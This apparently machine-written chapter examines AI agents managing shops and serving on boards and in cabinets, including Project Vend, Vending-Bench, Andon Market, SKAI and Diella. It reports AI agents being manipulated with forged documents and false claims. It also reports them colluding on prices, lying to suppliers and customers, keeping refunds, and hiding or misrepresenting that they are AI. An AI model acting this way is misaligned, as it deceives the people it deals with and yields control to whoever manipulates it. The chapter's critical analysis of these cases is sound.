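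## AI agents put in charge of small businesses

Since 2025 a few companies have let AI agents run small businesses and have published accounts of what happened. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, set up the best-documented of these businesses. Nobody can test gradual disempowerment on a whole society, but a small business is easier to test because it has one owner, a stated goal and a bank balance that anyone can check.

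### A month running an office shop

The first was a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

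Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered messages on Slack from its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and keep notes. For physical work, it had to hire people from Andon Labs by the hour. Andon Labs also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic charted the loss but did not state a total in its text. It traced the steepest fall to a purchase of metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others then wanted one, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Claudius also passed up easy profits, such as when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that costs $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

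Claudius's discounts reveal more about control. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius rightly agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius had to rely on its notes.

On 31 March the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not explain what had caused this behavior.

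Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of its errors, so AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions, and total sales had passed $14,000.

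### An AI chief executive to enforce discipline

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company tried some of those repairs. It moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers and orders. Claudius could now always see what an item had cost. Anthropic still did not let it make payments itself, so that a human would check each purchase.

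Claudius also got a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, with the title of CEO. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back to it. Seymour required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep every price at or above a 50% margin. Anthropic hoped this would stop careless discounts and free gifts.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight for every one it refused, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also doubled the number of store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which give up all the revenue from a sale, where most discounts give up only part. The number of discounts alone was therefore a misleading measure of Seymour's performance.

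The business started to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic suspected that this happened in spite of Seymour, the CEO. It gave more credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them to a customer. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

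If an organisation has one copy of a model supervise another, the two are likely to share more blind spots than a human manager and subordinate would. Anthropic had better results with an agent that did a separate job, designing T-shirts and other merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

People still had to catch some of the errors. An engineer asked to lock in a price for a large onion purchase in January, and both agents were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

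### Talking the agents into a change of boss

Staff also found they could persuade Claudius to change who was in charge. Anthropic had held a vote on a name for the new CEO, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their whole part of the company had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to return the post to Seymour.

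In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the system in their newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern wrote an account of the test, which To Vima republished. The machine had no sensors or locks. Stern stocked it by hand and logged its contents, and the agent had to rely on what people told it was inside.

The version of Claudius without a CEO, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. When a colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5,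 a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red.

The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, held out for a while. Long then showed Claudius a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also showed it fake minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's approval power and halted all for-profit vending. Claudius told Seymour, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, which made everything free again.

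Claudius was still trying to make a profit when it sold the tungsten cubes badly, but the forged minutes replaced profit with another goal. A good subordinate accepts new goals from people with the authority to set them, but these agents couldn't tell who had that authority. A human manager who received such surprising minutes could phone a director to check them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long message history might have made the agent more likely to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's users get. Most customers don't spend hours trying to make a vending machine's agent fail, but a business that handled more money would attract people with stronger reasons to try.

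### A simulated year, starting with $500

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version, gives many models the same business to run. In the current edition, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent that loses track of its goal can make many mistakes before the run ends.

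In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with $15,514.70, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's total (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

The agent is instructed to maximise its profits and bank balance, and told that only the final balance counts. Some models that score well under these instructions also cheat. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, finished with about $8,017, compared with an earlier $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs, as reported by Inc., Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then kept the money.

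Andon Labs also runs a competitive version called Arena, in which, according to Futurism, each agent has its own machine at the same location. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a match between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

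Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices. Across six Arena runs, it refunded customers a total of $8.54.

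It's unclear whether cheating helps agents earn more on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, showed none of their deception, and scored lower. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate test that Andon Labs lists under robotics, so it may have been less capable at some tasks. Andon Labs attributes the highest scores to steady work through the year and to good purchase prices, which an agent can get by honest bargaining. The leaderboard lists only balances, so readers can't tell from Astra's score how it treated its suppliers and customers.

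### Too weak to hold a goal, or strong enough to pursue a bad one

Claudius and Opus 5 failed in nearly opposite ways. Claudius had a reasonable goal, to run a profitable shop, but anyone who argued for long enough could get it to do something else. Opus 5 pursued its goal for a whole simulated year, but the goal left out honesty, the law and anything that would happen after the year ended.

The last of these omissions can affect decisions about refunds. Suppose a customer whose purchases bring in $2 of profit a month asks for $3.50 back, and she'll never return if the agent refuses. For an owner who plans to keep the machine for another year, the refund is worth paying because refusing it would save $3.50 but lose $24. But if she asks in the final week of the test, the agent's score includes only the $3.50 saved by refusing.

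The two failures need different remedies. A weak agent needs better memory, tools and procedures, as Claudius did. An agent like Opus 5 would use the same improvements to pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Its owner has to change the goal, or add rules and check that the agent follows them. Telling it about the law would probably not be enough, since Opus 5 noted the law and then proposed similar schemes anyway.

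A weak agent's failures are also easier to notice. Anthropic could see from the accounts that Claudius was losing money, but an agent that withholds refunds and colludes on prices makes the accounts look better. An owner who watched only the balance would be in the same position as the councillors who watched only the cost per bus trip. Some owners might even prefer to give a broad instruction to make money, because then they don't have to ask for anything dishonest.

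Opus 5 might not treat real customers the same way, because Vending-Bench resembles a game. The instructions made money the only measure of success, nobody lost real money, and people also bluff in games. But real employers also set narrow targets, as Wells Fargo did, and agents in Andon Labs' real businesses have sometimes misled people to get a result.

### Shops with a lease and human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and prices, found contractors and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs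 also helped with permits. Luna scheduled nobody to work on opening day and had to get one of the new employees to come in at the last minute.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Mona, an agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm, posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it reasoned that officials would give a human priority. In both cases the agent had a sensible goal and pursued it by misleading someone. Mona also made simpler errors. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would have exploded.

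Andon Market loses money. Luna estimated the shop's costs at about $14,300 a month, compared with revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an account of a visit by the news site SFGate, which described a shop that by September 2026 had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs still hopes to keep Luna running for the length of the lease, because it opened the shop to learn what an AI manager can do.

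Luna is failing at its goal of running a profitable shop, but the shop can still be worth the rent to Andon Labs, which wants evidence and perhaps attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for the start-up. This seems too harsh, since the company does publish its agents' failures. But the shop's survival depends on what Andon Labs will pay for, so it isn't a sign that the AI is managing well.

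The dismissal Barmann wrote about happened in August 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's policy but lost track of it, and acted only after a reminder. Many human managers would have made the same decision sooner.

Luna can manage the staff day to day, but Andon Labs is responsible for them. The company employs them, guarantees their pay and has promised that nobody's livelihood will depend on an AI's judgement alone. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg, adds that the company's human team handles personnel matters, including pay when Luna cancels a shift.

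### Skyfall's plan to double a company's revenue

Skyfall AI, a start-up, wants to give AI more control of a business than Andon Labs has. Its founders built Maluuba, an AI company that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small online retailer or a company selling software to other businesses, and let its AI run it. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) stressed that there would be no human chief executive. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported that the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and has promised to document the experiment publicly, including any failures.

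Skyfall's co-founder Sam Pasupalak argues that a chief executive makes hundreds of decisions a week and that automating the job takes more than a chatbot. Skyfall's software simulates thousands of possible decisions and predicts their effects on the business. This addresses the weak agent's problem but does little for the other one, because a better simulation only helps the AI reach whatever target Skyfall has set.

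Revenue is a poor target because it can rise while the company loses money. Suppose the company takes 1,000 orders a month at $50 each, and each order costs it $40, so it earns $10,000 in profit on $50,000 in revenue. If the AI cuts the price to $38 and orders rise to 2,700, revenue more than doubles to $102,600, but the company now loses $5,400 a month. Claudius's tungsten cubes similarly brought in revenue but lost money on each sale. Skyfall could avoid this by also setting a minimum profit and tracking how many customers stay.

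Humans would keep the legal and regulatory duties of signing the acquisition documents, setting up the banking and filing taxes. Company law in many places would require people for some of this anyway. None of these duties would let them veto the AI's prices or spending. Skyfall would own the company, though, and could presumably stop the AI by cutting off its access to the bank account. That would be a blunt control, useful only if someone at Skyfall understood the business well enough to know when to use it.

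Skyfall had not yet bought a company when it announced its plan in July. Even if it had bought one that day, the six months would not end until late January 2027, so its promise to double revenue remains untested.

### Kai-Fu Lee's case for an AI boss

Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, thinks companies in general need an AI boss. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) reports in *Why Kai-Fu Lee thinks companies need an AI boss* that Lee expects AI to change companies more radically than most chief executives expect. Lee says they face a Darwinian choice if they want more than "AI theater", and he also makes a forecast about the competition between China and the United States.

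If the choice is Darwinian in the usual sense, companies that adapt will survive and the others will die out. This resembles the argument that managers will delegate to AI because their rivals do. It holds only if AI bosses perform better than human ones, or nearly as well for much less money. The evidence from the shops doesn't support that so far and, taken alone, favours human shopkeepers. Claudius went bankrupt at the *Wall Street Journal*, and Andon Market would struggle to survive if its owner needed it to make a profit.

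Lee could fairly answer that the trend matters more than the early results. Anthropic's vending business went from losing money to making money within a year, mostly through better models, tools and procedures. The best Vending-Bench score is now nearly three times Gemini 3 Pro's. Andon Market ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it opened, and stronger models have come out since. A company that waited until AI managers were clearly better might face competitors with years of practice.

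But the Vending-Bench results also weaken his case, and better models may not fix the problem. Selection favors whatever keeps a company alive, which in the short run can include fixing prices and withholding refunds. So even if Lee is right that companies run by AI will win, their owners and customers may not get what they wanted. The phrase "AI theater" also describes a shop that has plenty of press coverage and no customers.

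### From a shop to a large organisation

Running a shop quickly shows whether operational goals are being met. An owner knows within days whether a price was too low or a shelf was empty. These trials tested strategy much less, because people made most of the strategic decisions. Anthropic chose to open an office shop, and Andon Labs committed to 36 months of rent, or $270,000, on a site in San Francisco. Luna chose what kind of shop to open, which is closer to strategy, but a few months of poor sales can't show whether the idea or the location was bad.

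The head of a large organisation also spends much of her time helping shareholders, staff, regulators and customers, who want different things, agree on something they can all accept. Claudius didn't have to do this to run a vending machine, because it had one goal from the start. When people presented it with a conflicting goal, it often gave in to whoever had written most recently or had produced the most official-looking document. That weakness would probably be more dangerous in a ministry or a multinational, where managers regularly take instructions from people they have never met.

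Large organisations have protections that a vending machine business lacks. A legal department would probably have stopped the onion contract, and a finance team would have asked for proof of the board's decision. An AI executive surrounded by competent people might therefore do better than Claudius did alone, but it would also be harder to remove. Andon Labs could end the newsroom trial by switching the agent off, and the journalists lost only cheap snacks. A company that had let its managers go would have to rebuild their knowledge before it could switch off its AI executive.

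### Control in the AI-run shops

The owners kept the ability to set and change goals. Anthropic put Seymour back in his post, and Andon Labs shut down the newsroom machine. Control over goals was much weaker below the owners, because journalists and pranksters could change what the agents were working towards.

The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting often failed. The newsroom machine had no sensors, Claudius invented facts, and decisions such as ending the discounts didn't last. Procedures fixed some of these problems. The agents were good at finding suppliers but couldn't cope with 70 determined journalists.

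The agent's goals conflicted with the owner's most clearly in the simulated shops, where Opus 5 pursued a higher bank balance at its customers' expense. In the real shops, the agents' eagerness to please customers did more damage, though Luna and Mona had begun to mislead people on their employer's behalf.

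## AI seats on company boards and in a cabinet

Anthropic and Andon Labs let AI agents run shops but kept the larger decisions for themselves. Two governments have moved to include AI in such decisions. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a voting seat on its board, and the United Arab Emirates announced that another would advise its cabinet. An adviser can influence more decisions than a voting member if people follow its advice and the voting member always sides with the majority.

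### Two earlier appointments

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that analysed data on life-science companies. Newspapers reported that VITAL would vote on investments like any other member. It was not legally a director, so its vote counted only if the human members chose to honour it.

In 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, created the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a system built by the Abu Dhabi company G42. Aiden has no vote, but according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a law firm's note for investors, it follows the discussion live, picks out themes and offers data and proposals.

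### SKAI and its vote

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund owned entirely by the Kazakh government, holds the state's stakes in companies that mine uranium, run the electricity grid and provide telephone services, among other things. The prime minister chairs its board, which approves the fund's budget and five-year plans and decides on bond issues and large purchases of shares in other companies.

The AI system SKAI joined the board of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna on 26 September 2025. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) quotes the fund's then head, Nurlan Zhakupov, who called the appointment "a quantum leap" in which people and technology start to make decisions together.

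The fund has uploaded all its board documents since 2008 to SKAI, which also analyses regulations and information about the fund's investments. SKAI has no access to the open internet and runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. SKAI's language model belongs to Kazakhstan's AI ministry. Ospanov says people have to upload the papers for each meeting and configure SKAI's participation.

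The fund introduced SKAI as an "independent" member, which is hard to reconcile with these facts. A human director would not seem very independent if they worked for a government ministry, had an office at a company the board supervised and read only what the fund's staff provided. The fund told the stock exchange that it had elected SKAI as an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report for 2025, counts four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member.

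In its first months SKAI attended six of seven board meetings, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund's managing director for digitalisation told a government briefing in January 2026 that each meeting had three to seven items, and that SKAI gave a conclusion on each one and then voted. That makes 18 to 42 votes. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reported that SKAI and the other members voted in favour on practically all of them.

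The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote would rarely matter even if it disagreed. With seven humans present, SKAI could affect the result only when they split four to three, by siding with the three to produce a tie. The tie would block a proposal that four humans supported, but a proposal that four opposed would still fail unless the chairman had a casting vote. The unanimous decisions of 2025 would have passed without SKAI.

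SKAI's conclusions could matter more than its votes, but they are much harder to judge from outside. The fund's attendance table and the official's remarks at the briefing don't show what SKAI advised on any particular item, or whether a member changed their mind after reading its advice.

The best public evidence of SKAI's work comes from its first meeting, in October 2025. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) credits SKAI with reporting that the fund's support for domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year. Purchases from them had risen from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. But the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497, so the average producer's sales to the fund rose by about 82%. If the goal was to support more Kazakh manufacturers, this was a worse result than the headline figure suggested. The account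 also gives the previous year's total as 414 contracts with 516 producers, which is almost certainly a mistake, since it would mean fewer contracts than suppliers. A good board adviser would point out both the fall in the number of producers and the apparent error in the contract figures.

SKAI also had no seat on the committees where directors do most of their detailed work. The fund's audit committee met 20 times in 2025 and reviewed 51 matters, including risk reports and financial statements. Its three members were all human, as were the three members of the committee on appointments and pay. People usually want an AI to read long documents closely, so it is odd that the fund gave SKAI a vote at the end of the process but no seat on the committees that read the documents.

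### The UAE's cabinet adviser

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares much of the cabinet's business, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The system would support decisions, analyse them as ministers made them and give technical advice.

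The system has no vote, so the ministers remain formally responsible for every decision. The announcement left open which ministry would configure the system, which documents it would receive and whether anyone would publish its advice. If no one publishes the advice, outsiders can't tell whether ministers follow it, ignore it or cite it to justify decisions they have already made.

The UAE's adviser could still have more influence than SKAI because it would serve so many bodies at once. Suppose a federal company asks its board to approve a new port, the board sends the plan to the council, and the council sends it to the cabinet. Normally, each group could catch errors the others missed. But if the same system advises all three and overestimates shipping traffic, it will probably make the same mistake each time. Anthropic's shop had this problem on a small scale because Seymour Cash ran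 on the same model as the agent it supervised.

Samruk-Kazyna may be moving in the same direction. Its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes more than 35 AI agents that work on finance, procurement, investment and other tasks on a single platform, SKAI Assistant. The fund plans to extend them to its companies from 2026 and aims for AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. Managers could then use SKAI Assistant to write a proposal that SKAI reviews for the board. The 70% target is also a proxy, since it measures how often people use AI rather than whether their decisions improve.

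### Why the law asks for a human director

Company law gives directors a great deal of power over other people's money, but requires them to act in the company's interests, take reasonable care and avoid conflicts of interest. If they fail, the company or its shareholders can sue them, and shareholders can usually vote them out. These threats work because a person can lose money, a job or a reputation. Shareholders can remove software too, but the threat of removal gives it no reason to be careful, and it has no assets for a court to seize.

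Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have "at least one director who is a natural person". The British rule is looser because the other directors can be companies. An AI system isn't a company or any other legal person, so it can't take one of those seats itself, but a company that took instructions from one might. Parliament legislated in 2015 to restrict corporate directors, but successive governments for years did not bring that provision into force.

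Kazakhstan's rule looks as strict as Delaware's. Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* allows only an individual to sit on a board, and forbids members to transfer their functions to anyone else. Samruk-Kazyna defended SKAI's appointment by pointing to a special law on the fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that the special law covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible, and that the general law applies to anything the special law doesn't cover. This seems clearly right, and the fund itself accepts in its sustainability report that the general law governs how it selects directors.

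The financial regulator agreed with the critics. In January 2026, an association of minority shareholders published the regulator's reply to its questions, the Russian news agency TASS reported. The regulator wrote that only a natural person may be a director, regardless of who owns the company, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. The association also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

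SKAI kept its seat on the board. In May 2026 a stock exchange notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (KASE, 2026), reported that the board "consists of eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. The fund's website still listed SKAI in late August. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the fund got a new head in December 2026, as President Tokayev called for major reform. The government can end any member's term early, so it could remove SKAI with a single decision.

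The appointment could stand despite the regulator's view, partly because few people can challenge it. Under Kazakh law, a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can go to court to contest a board decision that broke the rules. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and a director who sued would be opposing a board chaired by the prime minister.

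Investors could still lose money if a court did annul a decision. Ospanov suggests they ask the fund for a written promise to cover their losses. He is most worried about absentee votes, in which directors return a ballot without gathering. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 this way. Somebody has to fill in SKAI's ballot, and a court might consider that an illegal transfer of a director's functions. The court might also exclude SKAI when counting whether enough members had voted.

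### Bayern's company without people

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might already let software control a company, without any change to the rules for directors. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), which doesn't need a board. An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a private contract, the operating agreement.

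A person sets up an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and transfers money to the company. Then she resigns. If the law lets the company continue without members, it still owns the money, can still make contracts, and must still follow the program. The program can then buy, sell and sue through the company without becoming a legal person itself.

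This works only if the LLC can continue after its last member leaves. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC with no members for 90 consecutive days must dissolve. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statute doesn't list it among the rules that members may not change. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would accept such a literal reading. The 90-day period seems intended to give a company time to find a new member, for example after a sole owner dies, and legislators probably didn't mean to allow ownerless companies by leaving one rule off a list.

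There are also practical obstacles, since an LLC needs a registered agent to receive legal papers and banks want to know which people control an account. But a determined founder could pay people to provide these services, and they wouldn't need to know or care what the program is doing. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that such companies would appeal to criminals because there would be nobody to punish.

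The argument is still largely untested in court, but it shows that a rule about who may sit on a board doesn't cover every way of putting software in charge.

### American bills against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to close this gap. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company rather than the AI.

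Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and forbid them to own property or marry. It would also bar them from serving as company directors, officers or managers. This ban covers Bayern's case better because it applies to the job and not just the AI's legal status. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of Ohio's legislative session in late 2026.

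A law like this would have stopped SKAI's appointment but left the UAE's arrangement almost unchanged, because advisers hold no office. It also wouldn't stop a human director from always voting as the AI suggests. The most useful part of such laws may be the part about responsibility, since a director who can't blame the AI has more reason to check its advice.

### Operational goals for AI, strategic goals for people

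Chin and colleagues argue that AI may set operational goals, with checks, but should supply only analysis for strategic goals, because these are hard to prove wrong and give an AI few examples to learn from.

Samruk-Kazyna's records support the second reason. Its board considered 699 matters that an AI could learn from between 2019 and 2025, but most were items such as annual reports, budgets and transactions. The fund's present strategy runs from 2023 to 2032, so the records cover the start of that strategy but not the end of any ten-year strategy. SKAI has read the board's decisions, but nobody yet knows whether the most important ones were right.

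An AI could also get more examples by learning from other companies' strategies, but people write more about famous successes than about firms that followed a similar plan and disappeared. Oil funds and railways also operate in very different conditions, so a strategy that worked for one in the 1990s may not help much in predicting what would work for the other now.

The first reason is also well supported. The fund says ABAI, an AI system it uses in its oil fields, has cut the time needed to prepare decisions about injecting water into reservoirs from 40 hours to two, and yielded an extra 12,000 tonnes of oil in 2025, worth 1.5 billion tenge. Engineers can check the claim about extra oil against the wells' output and an estimate of what they would have produced without ABAI. The fund expects a benefit of 326 billion tenge by 2030, more than 200 times as much, but nobody can check most of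 that until then.

However, both reasons also apply to human directors. They have seen few ten-year strategies through, and at Samruk-Kazyna they serve terms of up to three years. Yerbolat Dossayev joined the board in December 2025, missed all three of the year's remaining meetings and left in March. If strategic advice is hard to test, an AI's record can't show that its advice is worse than a person's.

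The better argument for having people set strategic goals is that the goals have to be their own. An engineer who lets an AI choose the water pressure still has the same goal, more oil at a reasonable cost. But a government that lets an AI choose between more oil and cleaner air is letting it decide what the government wants, which even a perfect forecast would not settle.

The line between operational and strategic decisions is also hard to draw in practice. In August 2025 Samruk-Kazyna's board widened one of its performance targets, on completing major investment projects, to include projects that the president had ordered. Managers' pay depends partly on such targets, so a change that looks operational affects which projects get their attention for years. In the case of the council's bus routes, the choice of a measure quietly changed the goal in the same way. An AI that was free to adjust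 operational targets could change a strategy like this without proposing a new one.

Analysis can shape strategy too. An AI that compares three plans has influenced the choice if someone else would have included a fourth. Chin and colleagues' rule is still a sensible default, because it keeps AI mostly to work that people can check. It would be stronger if people also chose the measures the AI works towards and wrote down their options before asking for its analysis.

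### An adviser whom everyone follows

SKAI and the human directors agreed on almost everything. This could be because the directors follow SKAI or because SKAI imitates them. The fund gave SKAI 17 years of the board's documents, and an AI that had learned from those would probably recommend what the board usually does.

The rate of agreement can't settle this. Suppose a board considers 40 proposals and approves 38, because managers rarely bring it anything it is likely to reject. An AI that recommended approving every proposal without reading them would agree with the board 95% of the time, and a brilliant adviser might agree no more often.

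A board could test how its members use an AI's advice by having them record a provisional vote before they see it. If they often changed their votes to match the advice and the new votes turned out to be right, the AI would be a useful adviser. The board could also have someone put a deliberate mistake into the AI's analysis. Members who changed their votes just as readily in that case would be following it blindly. There is good evidence that people defer to machines in this way, so a board shouldn't assume it is an exception.

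A company can follow its tax lawyer's advice every time for 20 years and still control its own goals, because it chose the lawyer, could get a second opinion and would hear from the tax office if the advice was bad. If an AI gives bad strategic advice, the company can go years without a comparable warning. It may also have no second opinion if its managers, committees and board all use the same system.

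Personal risk can make an AI's advice almost binding on a minister. If she rejects the advice and fails, she will have to explain why she ignored it, but if she follows it and fails, she can say that she relied on the best analysis available. An AI adviser with no vote could therefore decide most questions, even though every minister remained free to disagree. A cabinet could reduce the problem by requiring ministers to give their own reasons whether they accept or reject the advice.

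Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff, or from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. If courts extended that protection to AI, directors would have a personal incentive to follow its advice, even when doing so was bad for the company.

### Control in the boardroom and the cabinet

In both countries, humans can still set and change goals. The Kazakh government chooses the fund's strategy and can remove SKAI, and the UAE's ministers make the decisions.

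The cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is more doubtful. SKAI's first report to the board highlighted a figure that looked better than the full data. In both countries, one AI system may come to advise people who are supposed to check one another's work.

SKAI probably adds to the board's capacity, since no human director could remember 17 years of documents. That will help only if the members ask it difficult questions and someone can tell when its answers are wrong.

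SKAI's goals seem to fit the government's wishes well, since a ministry owns its model and SKAI votes with the prime minister. That would be good in an assistant, but an independent director is supposed to object when the majority is making a mistake, and the public record contains no example of SKAI doing so.

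## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025, Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, minister of state for artificial intelligence, a grander title than Kazakhstan or the UAE gave their systems. It promised that this would end corruption in public tenders, in which companies compete for a public contract and officials choose among their bids. Fourteen months later, the government was still preparing to build the software that would let Diella take part in tenders.

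### From website assistant to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where people apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, built Diella with help from Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. The assistant directed people to the right service, at first only in text and later also through a speaking avatar in traditional dress. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The government also counted 36,000 documents with Diella's digital stamp, although the portal's existing software produced them.

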